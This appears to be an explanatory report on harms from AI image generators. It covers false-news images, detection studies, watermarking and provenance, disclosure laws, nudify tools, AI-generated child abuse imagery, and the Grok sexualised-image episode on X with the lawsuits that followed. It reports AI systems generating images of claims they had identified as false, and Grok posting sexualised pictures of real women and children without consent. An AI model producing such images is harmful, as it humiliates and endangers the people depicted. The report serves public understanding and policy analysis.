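OpenAI's and Google's systems identified every claim as false but still generated images of most of them. Ye and colleagues argue that current safeguards check what an image depicts but not the claims in it. A newspaper page with a false headline, for example, contains no nudity or gore to detect.

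They propose making the system check a claim before drawing it. This would help less with Grok and Seedream, which failed to recognise about half of the claims as false. It could also hinder a film-maker who needs a fictional newspaper. A system without access to current news couldn't check a claim about this morning's events.

*Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) had reported that Nano Banana Pro produced pictures for all 30 false claims tested. The lower rate for Nano Banana 2 doesn't show that Google has tightened its rules, because the two tests used different claims.

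Openly hateful pictures are much harder to get from a commercial system, as OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 showed, but people who run an open model can leave out the filters. In *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), Yiting Qu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to adapt known hateful memes to new targets, such as a particular person or community. With one editing method, 24% of the results kept the features of the original meme and showed the new target. Later open models follow instructions much better, so that figure is out of date.

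Filters can also miss content that is hateful only when several pictures are seen together. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines picture stories whose panels look harmless one by one but are hateful in sequence, so a filter that checks each picture separately would pass them all. A filter that can't check whether a story is true could also miss a mock news report that accuses a minority of an invented crime, because it looks like any other news report.

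### Telling generated pictures from photographs

The results of tests on people vary widely. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) had 1,664 adults each judge whether 20 portraits were real or AI-generated. The tests ran between August 2025 and January 2026 and drew on 70 photographs, 70 faces from ChatGPT-4o and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. People were right 85.2% of the time on average, and ChatGPT-4o's faces were harder to judge than Imagen 3's. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and 0.2 among those using computers. On a phone, a 60-year-old would therefore score about 18 points lower than a 30-year-old, on average.

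*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 12,500 people who played a Microsoft quiz told real images from AI-generated ones with only 62% accuracy, across about 287,000 judgements. According to PC Gamer, the quiz used 350 real pictures and 700 generated by older models such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.

Two-thirds of the pictures in each collection were AI-generated. If people saw them in that proportion, answering "AI" every time would have scored 67%, which is higher than the quiz players' score but 18 percentage points lower than that of Kim and Kim's participants.

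How often people spot generated pictures depends heavily on which pictures are chosen, so these results don't show that newer ones are easier to spot. One study used only portraits, while the quiz also included photographs in which AI had replaced just a part. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose 120 difficult cases, with the generated images coming from Midjourney, and 165 users were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

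Even within one study, people's accuracy at telling generated pictures from photographs depends on the picture. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly judged 76% of generated pictures and 74% of photographs on average. For individual pictures, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99% for generated ones and from 28% to 92% for photographs. The hard cases matter more than the average because someone who wants to deceive can make dozens of pictures and publish the most convincing.

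Training may help. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a benefit in an experiment where each participant judged 80 pictures in two rounds. Automatic detectors are not a dependable substitute for human judgement. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that existing detectors do worse on pictures from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 than on those from earlier generators.

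### Too many fakes, or too much doubt

People disagree about how generated images do most of their damage, and one view is that they mislead mainly through their volume. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI labels, states that genuine-looking false content "has flooded" social media.

Studies of fact-checked falsehoods up to 2024 give this view only limited support. *AMMeBa* (2024) found that generated images made up a tiny share of fact-checked image manipulations until about the start of 2023, when their share began to rise rapidly. But the share of false claims that relied on images did not rise with it, so generated images may partly have replaced other kinds of fakes. *"Image, Tell me your story!" Predicting the original meta-context of visual misinformation* (2024) found that fake images remained a small,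 stable share of the images fact-checkers examined. The most common problem was a picture presented out of context, such as an old photograph of a flood passed off as new.

Both counts predate the current generators. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check and can check only a limited number, so the total could rise a lot while the share stays stable.

The opposing view is that fakes matter mainly because they let people dismiss real pictures as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made, but other pictures and videos of the event showed the crowd was real.

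People often doubt real pictures. They judge photographs with 74% accuracy, calling about a quarter of them fake, and 72% of answers were wrong for the photograph that fooled the most people. It is less clear whether liars benefit from this doubt. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation regained some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiments did not test photographs.

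There is not enough evidence for either view of the main danger. The Lancaster hoax needed a single picture, and the Pitt swindlers needed only a few, because they sent them to someone who already had a reason to act. A large volume of fake images probably does more harm by wasting fact-checkers' time, and it also makes false denials more believable.

### Signed records and hidden watermarks

Developers have two main technical responses. One is a signed record of a picture's origin, in a format called C2PA after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The camera or generator lists what made the picture, when it was made, and how it was edited. It adds a hash of the picture and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash. If even one pixel has changed,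 the hashes no longer match.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key made those statements about that exact picture, but the scene may still be fake, since a signing camera can photograph a fake image on a screen. The record is stored in the picture's file, so a screenshot loses it, and a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is real or fake.

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides a watermark in the pixels. One neural network changes the picture slightly, and another learns to detect the change even after cropping or compression.

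A simpler kind of watermark shows how a change can be invisible and still detectable. A program keeps a secret random pattern w of +1s and −1s, one for each of the N = 262,144 pixels in a 512-by-512 picture. It adds the pattern to the pixels' brightness, which runs from 0 to 255, so no pixel changes by more than 1. To find the mark, a detector compares each pixel's brightness x with the picture's average x̄ and computes

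c = (1/N) Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50, c will usually be within about 50/√N, or 0.1, of zero. In a marked picture, c is close to 1, ten times as large. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its area, the typical error doubles to 0.2, but c is still five times as large as the error, provided the detector can line up the pattern with the cropped picture.

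Detecting a SynthID watermark in a picture is strong evidence that tools from Google, or from another company that uses SynthID, made or altered it. If no watermark is detected, the picture may still be AI-generated, because some generators don't add one and watermarks can be removed. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a program that removes many kinds of watermark without information about how they work.

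Marks are of little use to the public if social media platforms discard or ignore them. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real. The same month the publication *Indicator* reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-made pictures and videos in its test. Both tests predate the laws that now require marks.

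### Disclosure laws

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies that provide generators must add machine-readable marks to their output, and people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this to viewers. The Act's definition of a deepfake, which Massa, Grech and Scicluna quote, covers realistic false pictures of places and events as well as of people, so the Lancaster bridge picture would qualify. But the duty to disclose does not apply to personal, non-professional use, which may exempt many hoaxers.

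The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Newer ones got no extra time. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and companies that don't follow it must show that their own method is equally adequate.

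California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, gives the date as 1 August, but the text the California Legislature passed sets it as 2 August. The state then rewrote much of the law in SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the state's law used to cover only generators with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any that is publicly accessible in the state. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one in pictures, video and audio where technically feasible, giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. The hidden label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to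 remove. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a picture.

If a provider knows that a licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* adds that sites hosting AI models may not distribute generators that break the rules, and that each violation can cost $5,000.

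From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California will have to detect standard provenance records and let users inspect them. The 2025 amendment that introduced this duty also forbids platforms from knowingly removing these records where keeping them is technically feasible. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices will have to include a way to record where a picture came from, which should make it harder to dismiss a genuine photograph as fake.

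## Sexual images made without consent

A fake nude, unlike a hoax, can humiliate the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake. People once made such pictures in darkrooms and later in Photoshop, which took skill. Since 2022, image generators have automated most of the process.

### Open models and nudify services

Once Stable Diffusion's weights were public, users could train the model further on photographs of one person. Businesses also began to offer "nudify" websites and apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a study of 20 popular nudify sites, many of which target women.

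*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the best count of the models used to make such pictures. The researchers searched Civitai, a site where people share image models, for models their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Nearly all of these were versions of open generators adapted to draw one real person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. The researchers also labelled a separate set of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. About 2,080 depicted real people, and 96% of those people were women.

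Download counts don't measure how many sexual images people made, because a user may make thousands with one model, or none. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude", but Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages, so makers had a reason to hide what a model was for. The count of models omits those that people share privately, and it doesn't give the number of victims, because several models can depict the same person. Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

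Models of real people made up about 4% of the hand-labelled models on Hugging Face and 18% of those on Civitai. Hugging Face's rules required the consent of the people depicted. Civitai's rules covered images on its own pages but not what a model could produce after someone downloaded it. The two sites also attract different users, so the rules may explain only part of the difference. The Oxford count predates May 2025, when Civitai, the main host of models of real people, banned them altogether under pressure from payment companies.

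### Generated abuse images of children

*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) reports that the British charity identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. These included 3,443 videos, an increase of 26,385% according to *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (YJLC, 2026). That percentage implies only 13 videos in 2024, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586.

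The charity counts only what its analysts find and assess, so a lower total for still images does not necessarily mean that offenders made fewer. One large discovery can change the total, and pictures that stay on an offender's computer are never counted. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, writes that 65% of the AI-generated videos fell into the most serious category in British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

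The number of reports grew at a different rate from the number of images. The Internet Watch Foundation received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can cover a single image or a page full of them. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* gives a total of 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so less than 0.2% contained AI-generated material.

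The American figures are much larger. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives technology companies' reports of suspected abuse images, counted about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in material it had collected to train AI, so the 2025 total greatly overstates the number of generated images.

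In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The figures include fakes made with ordinary editing software and leave out children who don't know about the picture or the service.

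### Asking people about it

Surveys can reach victims who never report anything, but the results depend heavily on the question. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Hundreds of pupils can hear about a single picture, so the share of victims must be far smaller. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, about 6% of Americans aged 13 to 20 said that someone had made a fake nude of them. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues asked more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. Such surveys can't count people who don't know that a fake of them exists, and those who answer may not know how the picture was made.

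### Grok on X

Someone using a nudify service had to find the tool, upload a photograph, and post the result somewhere else. On the social network X, users could do all of this in one public reply, because the network's chatbot, Grok, answers people who address it in a conversation and its answer appears in the same thread. Grok's developer, xAI, and X both belonged to Elon Musk and are now part of SpaceX. Virginia later stated in a lawsuit that Grok's image tools had reached all users in December 2025 (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026).

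On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the chatbot with requests to undress or sexualise women and children in real photographs. In a *New York Times* report, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

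Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit organisation, used an AI tool to classify a random sample. The *Times* used two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics, a European research group, published the third analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on 5 January.

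| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 11 days starting 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53%, of which 81% women |

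These results are more consistent than they appear. In the AI Forensics sample, about 43% of all images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the *Times* figure. The Center's share is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the numbers behind the Center's estimate. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, and the same share of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period is about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which scales up to about 23,000. With a random sample of this size, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

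The definition of a sexualised image affects the estimate more than chance does. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. The Center did not look at the prompts. A
picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit would count, and so would a user's picture of himself in swimming trunks. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number made without consent is unknown. The estimate also leaves out images people made privately in Grok's own app.

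Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image could remain available at its direct URL.

### The restrictions and what remained

X limited Grok's image tools to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, it said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing, and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website. Conger and colleagues reported that users could still make sexual content there in private.

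Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, measured how often Grok still made sexualised pictures of real people for users on X between 19 February and 27 March. They collected 2 million public conversations with Grok, of which 50,041 contained a Grok-made image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these in which a user had apparently requested and received such a picture. A researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those cases, the rate is 2.94%.

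The true rate could be somewhat higher. The model's reported accuracy implies that it missed roughly one case among the 100 unflagged conversations the researchers checked. If it missed the same share of all unflagged conversations, it missed about 470 cases, and the true rate would be 4%.

Comparing the 65% and 3% figures does not show how much the restrictions reduced the problem, because the Center counted any sexualised image, while the Delft researchers counted only explicit requests about real people. The Delft study also has no data from before the restrictions. It does show that the practice continued throughout the five weeks despite the restrictions.

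The 1,526 cases involved 839 users. The nine most active made a fifth of the requests, but the 669 who appeared only once made 44%. Suspending repeat offenders would therefore help a good deal but leave a large share of requests unaffected.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and authorities in Britain, India, France and the United States began investigations. The European Commission opened a formal inquiry into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission could fine X up to 6% of its annual revenue, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The law also lets researchers request public data from platforms. The Delft team applied in late 2025 to study Grok's risks, and X refused. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, accuses X of also blocking research by the organisation AlgorithmWatch,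 and writes that Grok is not the only source of AI-made sexual images on the network.

In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action against xAI. Moon (2026), in *xAI Sues Grok User For Generating Nonconsensual Sexualized Deepfakes*, reports that in July the company sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November. In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the Virginia Office of the Attorney General alleges that the company failed to prevent Grok from sexualising people without their consent, including children, while telling the public that its products were safe. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, claims that the company removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Oregon's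 attorney general, Dan Rayfield, makes similar claims in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports the reply from xAI, now named SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company called child sexual abuse material "abhorrent", whether real or generated, and said that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without consent belonged in Grok. It also said that the authorities should prosecute people who try to make such material.

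Both states rely on consumer protection law. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but a claim that a company misled its customers concerns the company's own statements. The states may therefore not have to establish who counts as the author of the pictures. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, and both states also ask for stronger safeguards.

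### Who the targets are

Women make up most of the targets in all of these counts. In the Delft study, 80.9% of the people whom Grok sexualised looked feminine. Men were a sizeable minority. Donald Trump was among the most frequent targets, and Musk was also targeted.

These figures mainly reflect whom users chose to depict. A biased model can add to the problem. Hawkins and colleagues cite research by Susan Hao and others in which generators sexualised women more often than men. Nobody has published a comparison of how often Grok refused the same request about a man and about a woman, which would separate the two causes.

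Private individuals made up 22.7% of the Delft targets, but this figure is uncertain because the AI model that assigned people to categories such as "celebrity" and "private individual" was right for only 52% of a checked sample. Fontana and colleagues consider the share conservative, since some people in other categories may have been private individuals, but the model may also have wrongly labelled others as private individuals.

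Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes a lawsuit from 18 November by the founder of MuslimGirl.com. Al-Khatahtbeh had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges that several accounts asked Grok for sexual versions and that Grok posted them under her picture. According to her, some showed her in lingerie, one removed her hijab and original outfit, and others put a racial slur on her forehead. She says the removal of the hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity". She also says that after she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. The allegations are unproven, and the article includes no response from xAI or X Corp.

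A picture of a woman's uncovered hair may be intimate if she covers her hair in public, but a filter trained to find naked bodies would pass it. Bot Mutiny mentions tests by the *Guardian* in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all removed a hijab from an AI-generated image. The Delft annotators used their own judgement of what was intimate, and the researchers acknowledge that this may also have left out forms of intimacy specific to a culture.

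### American law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

The Act punishes publishing a picture but not making it. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make these images, found that members knew this. They also knew that the law applies to platforms and people who share the pictures, while those who teach, advertise or request can continue. The study warns that enforcement may be selective because only the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

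The Act covers nudity and explicit sexual content, so many of the bikini pictures from January probably fall outside it. It is also less clear who publishes a Grok picture, since a user asks for it and the company's own account posts it. Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers argue that "a user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself." If courts agree, the company would be responsible as the maker of the pictures, and its protection as a host of other people's posts would not apply.

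MrDeepfakes, a large forum for sexual deepfakes, closed within a week of the House of Representatives passing the bill that became the Act in April 2025, after a service provider stopped serving it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for a deterrent effect on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, before the removal duty began. It used activity in each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how much fake material people would have posted without the bill and the closure. Actual activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites, and the study found no sign of removals.

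Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved elsewhere. That is plausible, but better image generators could also have increased fakes during those months without much affecting other pornography. On one site, the increase began before the bill passed. The researchers also did not subtract the activity lost at MrDeepfakes, so the total across all sites could have fallen even as the three sites grew. The data end eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so they can't show whether the removal requirement works.

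Minnesota went further and targeted the tools with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), it bars companies from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part absent from the original photograph. Penalties run up to $500,000, and victims can sue. xAI challenged the law three days before it took effect, calling it an overbroad ban on free speech. A federal judge refused in September to block it, but an appeals court put it on hold on 2 October while the case continues, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota’s AI ‘nudification’ law for now* (2026) reported. The appeals court gave no reasons, so its order is little indication of whether the law will survive.

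### British and European law

England and Wales criminalised sharing sexual deepfakes in January 2024, and in February 2026 it also became a crime to create one of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to. The British definition of an intimate image is broader than the American one and includes people in underwear, but an ordinary bikini picture may fall outside it. Prosecutors also have to identify the user, who may be anonymous or abroad.

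In Britain it is a crime to make a realistic child abuse image with AI, so a company that tests whether its model will generate CSAM risks breaking the law if it does. In November 2025 the government proposed, as part of its Crime and Policing Bill, to let approved developers and child-protection organisations run such tests under safeguards. The bill also made it an offence to possess or supply AI tools designed to create CSAM. Legal testing matters most before an open-weights release, because the developer can't undo it.

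In the European Union, a 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing sexual deepfakes, if this is likely to cause serious harm. It does not require them to punish someone who makes an image but doesn't publish it. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The agreement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply, so it is not yet clear how regulators will apply the ban to a general assistant that can be misused to make such images.

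### Dividing the responsibility

SpaceX Super Intelligence is right that the user who asks for the picture bears the most blame, since that user intends the harm or at least ignores it. But users' intentions can't explain why Grok's output rose fourteenfold in nine days and fell when X put the tool behind a paywall. People wanted such pictures before and afterwards. The company's decisions determined how easily they could get them and how many others would see the results. Unlike a prosecutor, a company that runs both the model and the network can check a picture before anyone sees it.

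xAI's free-speech argument deserves a hearing, since a broad ban on revealing pictures would catch satire, swimwear advertising and adults who want pictures of themselves. It is much weaker for realistic nudes of identifiable people who have not agreed, and it has no force for CSAM. The practical difficulty is that a filter may not recognise a harmful request. Three-quarters of the Delft conversations combined two or more kinds of change to a picture, and many of these would look innocent separately. Fontana and colleagues therefore want platforms to judge the whole conversation, including the original photograph and the finished image.

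Developers of open models can act responsibly mostly through the work they do before release. After that, the sites that host adapted versions have the most influence. They can't see what a user does with a download, but they can refuse a model built to depict a named person who hasn't consented. A few accounts supply much of the material. One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, almost 3% of the total. Civitai was evidently able to enforce a rule when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and the Oxford researchers found none there designed to produce photorealistic children.

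In a 2024 experiment by Li Qiwei and others, which Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported sexual images to X, some as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations but removed none of the others within three weeks. American copyright law gave platforms a strong reason to act on complaints, but until May 2026 no federal law gave them a similar reason to act on complaints from the person in the picture.
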